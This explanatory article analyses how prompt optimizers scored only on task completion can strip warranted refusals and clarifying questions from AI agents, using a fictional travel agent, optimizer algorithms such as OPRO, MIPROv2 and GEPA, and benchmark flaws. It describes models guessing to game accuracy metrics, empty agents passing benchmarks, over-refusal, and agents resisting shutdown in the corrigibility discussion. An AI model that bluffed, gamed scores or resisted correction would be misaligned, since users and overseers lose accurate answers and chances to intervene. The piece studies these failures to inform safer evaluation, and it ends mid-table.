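# How prompt optimizers scored on task completion affect refusals and clarifying questions

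## What a prompt optimizer is and what counts as deferral

A prompt optimizer is a program that tries different wordings of a language model's instructions, and sometimes different worked examples to go with them, to find the version that scores highest on a set of sample tasks. The instructions usually sit in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every user's message to tell the model what its job is and how to do it. Writing this text by hand is slow. According to DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a guide to an open-source framework for building applications on language models, wording that works on one model can also fail on another, or on the same model after its provider updates it. An optimizer replaces the hand-tuning with a search that the developer can rerun.

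A system prompt normally contains several requirements, such as an output format, citations and a rule about when to decline, while the score typically measures only one thing, most often whether the answer is correct (Han and Kim, 2026, *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*). If the score gives credit only for finished tasks, a refusal, an "I don't know" or a question to the user earns nothing, and the search may favour prompts that discourage all of them, even in cases where the developer wanted them. Few researchers have measured whether this happens, and their results are mixed.

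### The search loop

The search uses two language models, or one model in two roles. The task model performs the task with whichever prompt the optimizer is testing, and the proposer model writes new candidate prompts. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini for both roles. Han and Kim used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the proposer. DSPy recommends a larger proposer for small task models, which costs little because the proposer runs only a handful of times per search.

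The search starts from a seed prompt, which a developer usually writes. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a model drafts the seed from a few examples, and every later candidate is a mutation of that draft. The optimizer compares candidates by trying them on a development set of sample tasks and scoring each output with a metric, a function that returns a number, commonly between 0 and 1. Some optimizers split the development set. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, the proposer model studied failures from one half of the examples, and results on the other half determined which rewritten prompt to keep. The final measurement used a separate test set.

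The loop has four steps: propose, run, score and keep. The proposer model receives the current prompt and evidence of how it performed, such as failed examples or earlier prompts with their scores, and writes one or more new versions. One template in *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) lists past prompts from worst to best, followed by a request to critique the best one in order to reach a higher score. The task model works through the sample tasks under each new version, and the metric scores the outputs. The optimizer keeps the best-scoring versions for the next round and stops when the budget runs out or the scores level off. The budget can be small; the lightest setting in DSPy's guide tries about six candidates. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same loop as typical of the methods it surveys.

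*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an early prompt optimizer in which a model proposes a pool of instructions and the program keeps those that give the task model its best scores. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which added a running list of earlier prompts and their scores. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) extended the search from single prompts to whole pipelines of model calls. A DSPy optimizer takes a program, a training set and a metric, and returns a new program. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which tunes the instructions and examples for every step in such a pipeline. Its DSPy version is called MIPROv2.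 *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimizer of the same name that gives the proposer model written feedback on what went wrong as well as the score.

These methods search differently but share an objective. Write C for the set of candidates, seed included, and let the development set hold n tasks, each with an input x_i and reference material m_i, such as a correct answer or a unit test. The search looks for

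```
p* = argmax over p in C of  (1/n) · Σ_i μ( f(p, x_i), m_i )
```

where f(p, x_i) is the task model's output on x_i under prompt p, and μ is the metric. In words, p* is the candidate with the highest mean score on the development set. Zhou and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues state the goal as the highest expected score over all tasks of the kind, and the mean over the sample is the available estimate of that. The formula has no term for anything other than μ. If a sentence of the seed prompt never changes a score on the n sample tasks, this rule gives no reason to keep it and none to delete it. Cui and colleagues note that most methods optimize task performance alone, though a few add safety constraints or pursue several objectives at once.

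An optimizer may return a much longer prompt or the seed unchanged. For one step of a question-answering system, Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA a one-sentence seed and got back a long set of instructions with headings, practical strategies and lessons from earlier failures. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA returned a one-line seed unchanged on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one article. All 500 answers were identical before and after, so running an optimizer does not guarantee that the system's behaviour will change. On a set of mathematics problems in the same study, GEPA raised accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% with a much longer prompt, which increased the average input from roughly 163 tokens to 1,414.

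### Four kinds of deferral

Deferral is any output that returns the task to the user instead of completing it. Suppose an agent books travel for a company's employees. It can search flights and hotels, read the company's travel policy and pay with stored cards.

A clarifying question is a question about what the user wants, which the agent asks before it acts. If an employee writes, "Get me to Portland on Friday morning," the agent asks whether she means Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine. In an abstention, the agent declines to answer because it lacks enough information or confidence. If an employee asks whether his hotel's pool will be open in March and the hotel's listing gives no dates, the agent replies that it cannot tell. In a refusal, the agent has all the information it needs but declines because nobody should carry out the request, such as charging a private holiday to a colleague's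 card. The agent requests human input when the decision belongs to someone else. If the only remaining fare exceeds the policy limit, the agent passes the choice to the travel manager instead of paying, even though it knows exactly what the employee wants and how to book it.

Researchers do not always distinguish between these. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query. The reasons for abstaining can lie in the query (it is ambiguous, incomplete, or beyond what anyone could know), the model's own knowledge, or human values such as safety and privacy, so the term covers refusals too. Narrower terms are useful because an optimizer might leave refusals of harmful requests intact while removing most clarifying questions, and a pooled count would hide that difference.

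Single outputs are also harder to classify than the travel examples. Wen and colleagues count a cautious answer with a disclaimer, or a summary of several views that states no preference, as abstention. They also describe partial abstention, where a guess follows a statement that the model cannot answer. Some researchers detect such outputs by matching key phrases, and others use human or model judges. These methods may well disagree on borderline cases, so deferral figures from different studies are not automatically comparable.

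### Warranted and needless deferral

A deferral is warranted if the task's owner, the person or organization on whose behalf the system runs, would want it, and needless otherwise. The question about Portland is warranted if the agent might otherwise buy a non-refundable ticket to the wrong coast. If the employee had written "Portland, Oregon", the same question would only waste her time. Needlessly refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, is called over-refusal. For example, an agent over-refuses if it won't book a room in Kill Devil Hills, a beach town in North Carolina, because of the town's name.

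Whether an agent should defer depends on the deployment. If company records show that the employee flies to the Oregon office every week, the owner may prefer an agent that goes ahead without asking. Wen and colleagues' formal framework allows for this. In it, a system abstains fully if the query is unanswerable, if the model has no confidence in its response, or if the request or response conflicts outright with human values. In intermediate cases, the system's designer chooses how to weigh answerability, confidence and human values. Anyone who decides which test cases warrant deferral has to make similar choices.

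Measuring deferral with these labels requires two rates. The table follows the layout used by Wen and colleagues, with made-up figures for 100 requests to the travel agent.

| | Carried out correctly | Carried out wrongly | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary requests | 66 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 requests that warrant deferral | – | 5 | 15 |

The warranted-deferral rate is the share of warranted deferrals that the system makes, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The needless-deferral rate is the share of ordinary tasks that it hands back without good reason, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Neither rate means much alone, since an agent that defers on everything scores 100% on both and an agent that never defers scores 0% on both. The total number of deferrals is a poor substitute because it doesn't separate warranted deferrals from needless ones. If the total drops from 19 to 15 after optimization, the agent may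 have stopped making four needless deferrals, which is an improvement, or four warranted ones, which lowers its warranted-deferral rate from 75% to 55%.

Published metrics with similar names can differ from these. The needless-deferral rate matches Wen and colleagues' over-conservativeness score, but their "abstention recall" also counts wrong answers to ordinary questions as missed abstentions, presumably because a model that is likely to be wrong should have abstained. By that formula, the travel agent scores 15 out of 30, or 50%, while its warranted-deferral rate is 75%.

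### Deferral and corrigibility

Deferral matters to AI safety partly because it is connected to corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite a rational agent's default incentive to resist. The incentive arises because an agent that maximizes some goal will usually achieve less of it if somebody shuts the agent down or changes the goal. *Corrigibility* sets at least four conditions. A corrigible agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down both it and any new agents it creates. Nayebi (2026) restates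 the aim as a system that remains amenable to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray.

Deferral is only part of corrigibility. When an agent asks or declines before acting, people get a chance to step in. For example, the travel manager who receives the over-limit fare can reject it or notice that the policy needs fixing. An agent that stops asking removes those chances, even if its off switch works as well as before. But the four conditions do not require an agent to ask anything, and an agent can ask often and still resist correction. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is uncertain about its goal and is tasked with maximizing people's internal satisfaction. It would be keen to learn from people whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but they would still expect it to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. A travel agent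 that never asks a question but halts as soon as the manager tells it to does what corrigibility requires at shutdown. Refusal counts against corrigibility when the agent refuses an instruction to stop.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Corrigibility in AI systems* defines a corrigible agent as one with no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive its operators. Counts of questions and refusals do not measure incentives. A fall in warranted deferral after optimization would show that people have lost some of their chances to intervene, but it would be weak evidence at best that the system had become more inclined to resist them.

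Such a fall would change the system's behavior without changing the model. Agrawal and colleagues describe each component of an AI system as a prompt, a set of model weights, and input and output formats, and GEPA alters only the prompts. A developer can therefore end up with an agent that asks fewer questions or refuses less often while running the same model, and tests of that model under another prompt could miss the difference. The instructions that govern deferral may also be very short. In Han and Kim's question-answering prompts, a single sentence told the model to answer "UNANSWERABLE" when the context held too little information, and the optimizer could rewrite all the text around it.

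Zhou and colleagues showed early on that this kind of search can increase deferral. They used APE to choose among 200 candidate instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite models to repeat common falsehoods. Some of the instructions scored very high on truthfulness with answers such as "No comment", which counted as truthful but gave the user almost no information. One generated instruction explicitly told the model that it could decline to answer. On a metric that required answers to be both true and informative, the optimized prompts scored above 40%, compared with 30% for a human-written prompt, though the instructions tended to do well on either truth or informativeness and seldom on both.

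## How a completion score treats refusals and questions

A completion score gives credit only for a finished or correct task, so a refusal or clarifying question scores the same as a failed attempt. Whether refusing or asking lowers the expected score on a given task depends on how likely the model is to succeed if it goes ahead, and on how the metric scores errors, refusals and questions.

### When answering beats deferring

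Suppose a metric gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and c for a deferral. If the task model has probability p of being right, an answer is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average and a deferral is worth c. Answering pays when

```
p − λ(1 − p) > c,   which rearranges to   p > (c + λ) / (1 + λ)
```

If a wrong answer loses 1 point and deferring earns nothing, the threshold for answering is 50%. Raising the penalty to 3 points raises the threshold to 75%. Giving half a point for deferring, with no penalty for errors, also puts it at 50%. A completion score sets both the penalty λ and the credit for deferring c to zero, so the threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being right beats deferring. If the travel agent cannot tell whether a hotel's pool will be open in March, it scores better on average by saying yes, because that answer is sometimes right and saying "I can't tell"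 earns no points.

The score matters even if the task model has no information about it. If one prompt leads the model to guess where another leads it to refuse or ask a question, the first prompt scores higher by the share of guesses that happen to be right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the zero-threshold case. They call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Under such a grader, abstaining never maximizes the expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is correct, because at least one answer has a positive chance of earning the point and an abstention has none.

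They use this result to explain why hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, persist in finished models. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern and appear only once in that text, such as an obscure person's birthday, and a model that imitates the text well will get many of them wrong. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to make errors on at least 20% of them. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead. But developers judge their models mostly by benchmarks with binary grading, where a model that always guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know". The grading half of this argument applies directly to prompt optimizers, which also keep whatever scores best. The pretraining half has no counterpart there, because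 prompt optimization doesn't change the weights.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in four prominent leaderboards and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which runs unit tests on a model's fix for a software problem and scores a wrong fix the same as an admission of uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, an "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. The sample is small and was chosen for prominence, and the paper mentions a benchmark outside it, a test of social bias called BBQ, in which "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions. Still, a developer who uses a metric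 from one of the nine to search for prompts also adopts its treatment of deferral.

Model judges can give bluffs a further advantage. The same paper notes that these judges sometimes mark long incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics. A bluff can get credit through such a mistake, which raises the effective value of p.

### How much accuracy guessing can buy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The accuracy score puts o4-mini ahead by two percentage points, even though it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point, deducting just over 0.04 points for each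 wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, as would giving about 0.04 points for each abstention.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says that a model should ideally answer as many questions as it can while giving as few wrong answers as possible, and the benchmark's scoring has a separate category for questions the model does not attempt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that people often still report plain accuracy as the headline figure. A benchmark can therefore record abstentions properly and still reward guessing when people report only its accuracy.

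The two OpenAI models differ in much more than their willingness to abstain. The 2026 article comes closer to the choice an optimizer makes, because it holds each model fixed and changes only what surrounds the question. It tests four models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In one condition, the model received only the question. Another added a consistency check, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. In a third, the question was followed by a line stating the scoring rule, and the line for plain accuracy included an instruction never to abstain.

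| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with the consistency check | Correct when told never to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 46% |

The article's published scores give the shares of wrong answers and abstentions to within a percentage point or two. The consistency check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a search that selects on accuracy would reject it for each of them. When the scoring deducted a point for each error, the check raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28.

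The last column matters more for prompt optimization. For three of the models, which had abstained on at most 7% of the questions, the extra line changed accuracy by at most one point. Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained on about a third, and the line raised its accuracy by nine points. If that gain came entirely from questions it had previously left unanswered, roughly a quarter of its new guesses were right and the rest were new errors. An optimizer scored on accuracy would keep that line. Kalai and colleagues did not run an optimizer, so the experiment shows how large the reward for discouraging abstention can be, but not whether an optimizer would find the wording. It also suggests that the reward is small for a model that seldom abstains.

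### When asking pays

A clarifying question differs from an abstention because it can lead to a finished task. Let q be the chance of success after the user replies, and let k be whatever the metric deducts for asking, such as a charge for each extra turn. Without a penalty for errors, asking is worth q − k and guessing is worth p, so asking pays when

```
q − k > p
```

If the travel agent guesses which Portland the employee means, it may have an even chance of being right (p = 0.50). If a reply would raise that chance to 95% (q = 0.95) and asking deducts 0.05 from the score (k = 0.05), the expected score is 0.90 for asking and 0.50 for guessing. If wrong answers also carry a penalty of λ, asking scores higher when q − p > k/(1 + λ), so a smaller gain in certainty is enough to justify the question.

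All of this assumes that someone answers the question. Usually, the metric scores the task model's first output, so the question is the final output and q is zero. The condition then becomes −k > p, which no probability can satisfy, and the agent's question about Portland scores zero however sensible it is. Some benchmarks do simulate a user who replies. The same reasoning applies to a request for human input, where q is the chance that the travel manager's decision leads to a booking that passes the check.

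Kalai and colleagues do not model this case. They say their definition of an error does not cover ambiguous questions, because whether a reply is wrong depends on something the user meant but did not write. Their example is a question about phones that the model takes to be about cellphones when the user meant land lines. They list asking questions as another way to signal uncertainty but do not analyze this further.

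Refusals need separate treatment because they may have nothing to do with uncertainty. If an employee asks an agent to charge a holiday to a colleague's card, and the completion check looks only for a confirmed booking, then p, the chance of passing that check, may be close to 1. Declining then loses nearly a full point, and a more capable agent loses more because it is more likely to pass. Raising the penalty for wrong answers does little to protect such a refusal, because the check counts the forbidden booking as right.

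### One hundred tasks under a completion score

Together, these effects can determine which of two prompts scores higher. Suppose a development set has 100 tasks, of which 80 are clear, 12 are ambiguous enough that the owner would want the agent to ask a question, and 8 are requests that the owner wants the agent to decline. No user is available to reply. Prompt A tells the model to ask when a request is ambiguous and to decline what company policy forbids. Prompt B tells it to "never ask, always finish".

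| Tasks | Under prompt A | Points | Under prompt B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 clear | solves 60 | 60 | solves 62 | 62 |
| 12 ambiguous | asks on all 12 | 0 | guesses, 5 of them right | 5 |
| 8 forbidden | declines all 8 | 0 | passes the check on 6 | 6 |
| Score | | 0.60 | | 0.73 |

Prompt B leads by 13 points, but only two of those come from better work on tasks that the agent should have completed. Another five come from lucky guesses, and prompt B also made seven unlucky guesses that do not affect the score. The other six come from doing things the owner did not want done. Prompt A defers in all 20 cases where it should, while prompt B defers in none of them.

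Prompt B gets 11 points on the ambiguous and forbidden tasks, so it could solve 10 fewer clear tasks than prompt A and still win by 61 to 60. The owner would want a third prompt that kept prompt A's rules on deferral and matched prompt B's 62 clear tasks, but that prompt would lose to prompt B by 11 points.

An optimizer could in principle cut needless deferrals and keep the warranted ones, but this is difficult because one prompt serves every task. A general instruction about when to defer changes how strong a reason the model needs to hand a task back, and it does so for every input. In the 2026 experiments, for example, when the appended line rewarded abstention and set the confidence needed to answer at 50%, 75% or 90%, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, even though the weights and questions stayed the same.

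The earlier travel agent made 4 needless deferrals and 15 warranted ones. Adding a line such as "do not hand tasks back" might improve it by recovering the four ordinary bookings, but if the model obeys that line everywhere, it also stops making the 15 warranted deferrals. More specific wording could separate the two groups, for instance by telling the agent to ask about a destination only when two cities share the name and the employee's past trips don't settle it. A completion score gives no credit for that precision. On a mixed set with no user to reply, the blunt instruction scores higher because it also earns points for lucky guesses and forbidden bookings.

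### Development sets that contain only answerable tasks

Developers often have reference answers only for tasks that can be completed, so they may naturally build the development set from those. Dropping the 20 other tasks from the example leaves 80 clear ones. Prompt A scores 60 out of 80, or 75%, and prompt B scores 62, or 77.5%. Prompt B's lead, which had rewarded it for not deferring, shrinks from 13 points to 2.5, and the remaining lead comes entirely from better work. With 80 tasks, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 5 points, so this difference may well be luck.

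The reduced set hides this loss, however. Anyone who reads prompt B's outputs on the mixed set's 20 special tasks will see that the agent has stopped asking and declining, but the reduced set leaves those tasks out. A held-out test set from the same source does not help, since deferring is always a mistake on its tasks too. Prompt B would look slightly better in every test, and the developer would learn about the missing questions and refusals only after deployment.

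The haiku writer in DSPy's guide to GEPA is a harmless example. It receives a location, a season and a mood, and its optimized instructions are to return only the haiku. This causes no problem when the inputs are complete. If a user left out the season, however, a model that followed the instructions exactly would write about an arbitrary season instead of asking which one.

A metric that measures refusals directly can have the same flaw. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, includes a ready-made *Refusal Evaluator* that uses a language model to judge the latest turn of a conversation. A response that addresses the request scores 1.0 and passes, and a refusal scores 0.0. The documentation describes it as a way to catch agents that decline valid requests or have overly aggressive safety guardrails. Its sample inputs are a question about photosynthesis and a request for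 a poem about nature. On harmless requests like these, the average score is the share that the agent didn't needlessly refuse.

On the eight forbidden tasks, the same evaluator would give prompt A zero for declining them all and prompt B full marks for carrying them out. The evaluator has no input for whether a refusal was warranted, so the developer has to account for that through the choice of test cases or a custom instruction to the judge. An irrelevant reply does not count as a refusal unless it explicitly declines, so an evasive reply appears to score higher than an open refusal. The documentation does not specify how to treat a clarifying question. Strands Agents suggests pairing the evaluator with one that detects harmful content. If the two scores had equal weight, with 1 for harmless content and 0 for harmful, declining a harmful request and carrying it out would earn the same total.

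### Benchmarks on which doing nothing passes

The zero-threshold result assumes that every abstention scores zero, which is not true of some agent benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer and gives it tools and a set of company rules. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. This works well when the customer is entitled to what they want, but some tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state is then the same as the initial one, so the database will match it if the agent does nothing.

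*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that impossible tasks made up 38% of τ-bench's airline section and 6% of its retail section. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. The paper also reports a similar fault in WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, where some tasks have "N/A" as the correct answer and the model that judges them accepts an empty reply.

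A metric like this can lead a prompt search to favor inaction instead of action. An agent that always attempts the customer's request, and so fails every impossible airline task, has to solve 61% of the remaining tasks to match an agent that does nothing. If the task model is weak, a prompt that encourages inaction could score highest. In the retail section the figure is about 6%, so such a prompt is unlikely to score highest. Whether the search favors action or inaction depends on how many tasks have "change nothing" as their correct outcome and how well the task model does on the others.

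This kind of credit doesn't reliably protect warranted deferral either. The final database is the same whether the agent read the fare rules and explained why the ticket can't be changed or produced no text at all. Zhu and colleagues point out that the empty agent passes without knowing the airline's rules. The "No comment" answers in Zhou and colleagues' instruction search earned credit the same way.

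Even a metric of a few lines can reward a refusal. The first haiku metric in DSPy's guide gives 0 if the poem contains the name of the season and 1 otherwise. "I can't write this" would therefore score 1, while "Do you mean early or late autumn?" would score 0 because it names the season. The guide's longer metric also checks the number of lines and syllables, and a refusal would normally fail those checks.

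## How the search proposes and keeps prompts that discourage deferral

A completion score can reward a prompt for discouraging deferral only if the search produces such a prompt, which depends on what the proposer model receives. The optimizer then keeps or discards the prompt according to its rule for selecting candidates.

Suppose the travel agent's development set includes the request "Get me to Portland on Friday morning". The reference answer is a flight to Portland, Oregon, and the metric gives 1 for that booking and 0 for anything else. The seed prompt instructs the agent to ask when a destination is ambiguous, so it asks which Portland the employee means. Nobody replies, and the run scores 0. The travel agent is fictional, so what each optimizer does with this request is deduced from its algorithm, not observed.

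### Scores without explanations

The proposer model in OPRO receives a list of earlier prompts with their accuracies on the training tasks, sorted from lowest to highest, along with a few sample tasks. Yang and colleagues have it write up to eight new prompts per step, which they score and add to the list. The proposer gets no written account of what went wrong, so it must infer why one prompt scores higher than another. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which tests the method with smaller models, prints one such list for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In that list, "The answer is" scores 51 and "Let's solve the problem" scores 72.

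On a development set of 100 tasks, the unanswered Portland question lowers the seed's score by one point, and the list does not show which task lost it. The proposer can still compare prompts. If a prompt that allows questions scores 60 and one that says "never ask, always finish" scores 73, the proposer may well copy the second wording. But the two prompts could differ in ten other sentences, and the scores don't show which differences mattered. It follows that OPRO can spread a ban on questions once one has appeared, but its scores give the proposer little reason to write the first one.

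The sample tasks may give the proposer a stronger hint. An OPRO-style template in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) defines an output as wrong if it differs from the given one. If the samples include the Portland request, the proposer receives it with a finished Oregon booking as the given output, so any clarifying question would count as wrong.

OPRO could also lose a deferral rule by accident. It generates new prompts from the list instead of editing an existing one, so a new prompt doesn't necessarily keep the seed's rule. In a linear regression experiment, Yang and colleagues showed the proposer only the 20 best solutions so far. With a similar limit on prompts, those that allow questions could drop off the list, and the proposer could no longer build on their wording.

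OPRO sometimes changes only a short phrase inside a larger prompt. In the *Revisiting OPRO* template, for example, the optimizer writes a sentence that will start the answer. A deferral rule elsewhere in the prompt would stay in place, but the model can't easily ask a clarifying question if its answer has to start with "The answer is".

### Examples from successful runs

DSPy's optimizers collect the worked examples for a prompt by bootstrapping, which means running the program on training tasks and keeping the inputs and outputs of runs that the metric counts as successful. Cui and colleagues describe this step in MIPRO, which uses a default instruction to generate the successful pairs.

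Asking which Portland the user means scores 0, so that run cannot become an example. If the agent guesses Oregon on another run, the run passes and the optimizer can use it, but if it guesses Maine, the run fails and the filter drops it. The finished prompt might then show a request that names no state, followed immediately by a booking, with no sign that other guesses went wrong. The filter also drops refusals, so an example can show the agent charging a holiday to a colleague's card but not declining to. The filter alone could cause all of this, even if the written instructions still told the agent to ask and to decline.

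One of the MIPROv2-selected examples that Agrawal and colleagues print comes from IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise output constraints. The user asks for Harry Potter's social media handles in exactly eight bullet points. The reasoning from Qwen3 8B, the task model, included the point that a fictional character has no accounts of his own, but its answer listed eight accounts related to the franchise. Replying that he has none would have broken the eight-bullet rule. MIPROv2 therefore selected an example in which the model completed a request that had a false premise, though this does not show that the example made later answers less cautious.

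The filter is weaker inside a pipeline, because the metric scores the whole run. In another printed example, from HotpotQA, the program summarizes some passages, searches again and then answers. One summary states that the passages do not specify which league a footballer's team plays in, and the next step writes a search query to find out. The filter can also keep a step that fills a gap with outside knowledge. In an example from HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, the passages do not name the maker of Skittles, so the model supplies Mars from general knowledge and declares the claim true. The HoVer metric checks whether the program found the right documents, so it does not test that verdict directly. Bootstrapping under a completion score thus keeps deferrals out of the final outputs of its examples, but intermediate steps can still state that information is missing.

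MIPROv2 also writes candidate instructions before it starts comparing them. Cui and colleagues describe a common technique that MIPRO extends, in which the optimizer gives a model inputs with correct outputs and asks what instruction produced them. Their sample template describes a friend who "wrote an output for every one of the inputs". An instruction reconstructed from the travel agent's successful runs would describe an agent that always books. MIPRO also gives the proposer background such as patterns in the raw data, which might show that some requests are ambiguous.

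The search then pairs instructions with sets of examples. Agrawal and colleagues used 18 of each, which makes 324 pairings for one pipeline step and about 105,000 combinations for two. MIPROv2 tries only some of these. It chooses what to try next using a surrogate, a statistical model that estimates from the scores so far which choices tend to do well. At first the surrogate treats all choices as equally promising.

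The surrogate works with scores and never processes the Portland conversation. If trials with a "never ask" instruction score higher, the surrogate will choose that instruction more often. This stage does not rewrite anything, so if none of the 18 instructions discourages questions, the search cannot add one that does. It can still choose examples that have the same effect.

### Written criticism

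An agent gets the same score of 0 whether it booked the wrong airport, crashed or asked a sensible question, so the score alone doesn't show which of these happened. If the metric also returns written feedback such as "the model asked instead of answering", the proposer can use it to add "never ask for clarification" to the next prompt, without having to find that instruction by chance or infer it from a list of scores.

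DSPy's guide to GEPA contains a harmless parallel. Its short haiku metric returns the message "Don't reference the input season verbatim" with every score of zero. The guide then optimizes a prompt using a longer metric that also checks for repeated inputs, and the resulting prompt includes an instruction not to repeat the season or mood words verbatim. A complaint about a behaviour can evidently become a rule against it, although the guide does not separate the effect of the message from that of the score.

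GEPA doesn't need such a message, because its proposer also receives a record of the run, which for the Portland request contains the agent's question. By default, GEPA instructs the proposer to read the responses and feedback, extract task-specific facts and add any strategy that generalizes. If the feedback includes the expected booking, the proposer might write "Portland means Portland, Oregon" instead of a general ban on questions. That rule would help at a company whose employees fly only to the Oregon city, but at a company with offices in both Portlands it would replace a warranted question with a wrong assumption. The agent could still ask about other cities.

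In TextGrad, a language model criticizes the output, the program passes that criticism back through the steps that produced the output, and a model revises the prompt accordingly. Agrawal and colleagues note that TextGrad, like MIPROv2, still relies on a reward for the final result. Whether the criticism discourages deferral depends on the standard the critic applies. If the critic's instructions define success as the Oregon booking, it will probably criticize the clarifying question, and the revised prompt may forbid such questions. If the instructions tell it to consider whether the request was ambiguous, it could judge the question appropriate instead.

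Some templates leave little room for such a defence. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* prints instructions for PE2, another method based on criticism, that ask a model to explain why the current prompt got certain examples wrong. The model receives each wrong output alongside the reference answer. The instructions give it no explicit option to conclude that asking a question was right and the reference answer was too narrow.

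*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that revisions based on failed examples often overcorrect. Its optimizer, GRACE, gives the proposer three successful examples with every three failed ones and asks it to preserve what already works. This should limit sweeping changes, but when the score measures task completion, the successful examples contain no deferrals, so the proposer gets no example of a clarifying question or refusal worth preserving.

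GRACE has another step that could remove a deferral rule. After five rejected revisions in a row, the proposer simplifies the prompt, merges or removes redundant text and turns narrow conditions into broader guidance. A narrow rule such as "Ask about the destination if two cities share the name" could be lost in this step, because GRACE adopts the simplified prompt as its new starting point without requiring a better score. The final choice of prompt depends on validation scores, but losing the rule would not lower a completion score. Shi and colleagues tested GRACE on accuracy and similar measures, so this too is a deduction.

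### What GEPA keeps

GEPA splits its data into a feedback set, which supplies material for rewriting prompts, and a selection set, on which it compares the candidates. Each round works as follows:

1. GEPA chooses a parent from its pool of candidates and picks one of the parent's prompts to rewrite.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch from the feedback set. Agrawal and colleagues used three tasks.
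3. The proposer rewrites the prompt, and GEPA runs the new version on the same batch.
4. If the average score improves, the new candidate joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. If not, GEPA discards it.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Testing each rewrite on a batch of three tasks already makes it hard to add a deferral rule. A rewrite that only tells the agent to ask about ambiguous cities cannot raise the score when nobody replies, so it fails the test, apart from random variation. Such a rule could still enter the pool alongside other changes that raise the score. Deleting an existing rule also fails if the batch score stays the same. But if the batch includes the Portland request and the rewritten prompt leads the agent to guess Oregon, the average rises by a third of a point and the new prompt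 enters the pool. If 20 of 100 tasks warrant deferral, about half of all random batches of three contain at least one of them.

GEPA can keep a prompt as a possible parent even if it scores best on only a few tasks. For each task in the selection set, GEPA finds the highest score any candidate has achieved and lists every candidate with that score. It then removes any candidate if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It chooses parents from the remaining candidates with probability proportional to the number of lists each appears on.

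This can keep a prompt that does poorly overall if it solves an unusual task, but a correct deferral doesn't help a prompt in the same way. The table compares a careful prompt, which makes the agent ask about Portland, with a hasty one, which makes it guess. The scores are for a hotel booking, a flight booking and the Portland request, in that order. The last column is worked out from the algorithm.

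| Careful prompt | Hasty prompt | Hasty prompt's guess | Chance that the careful prompt is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Maine | 1/2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Oregon | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Maine | 0 |
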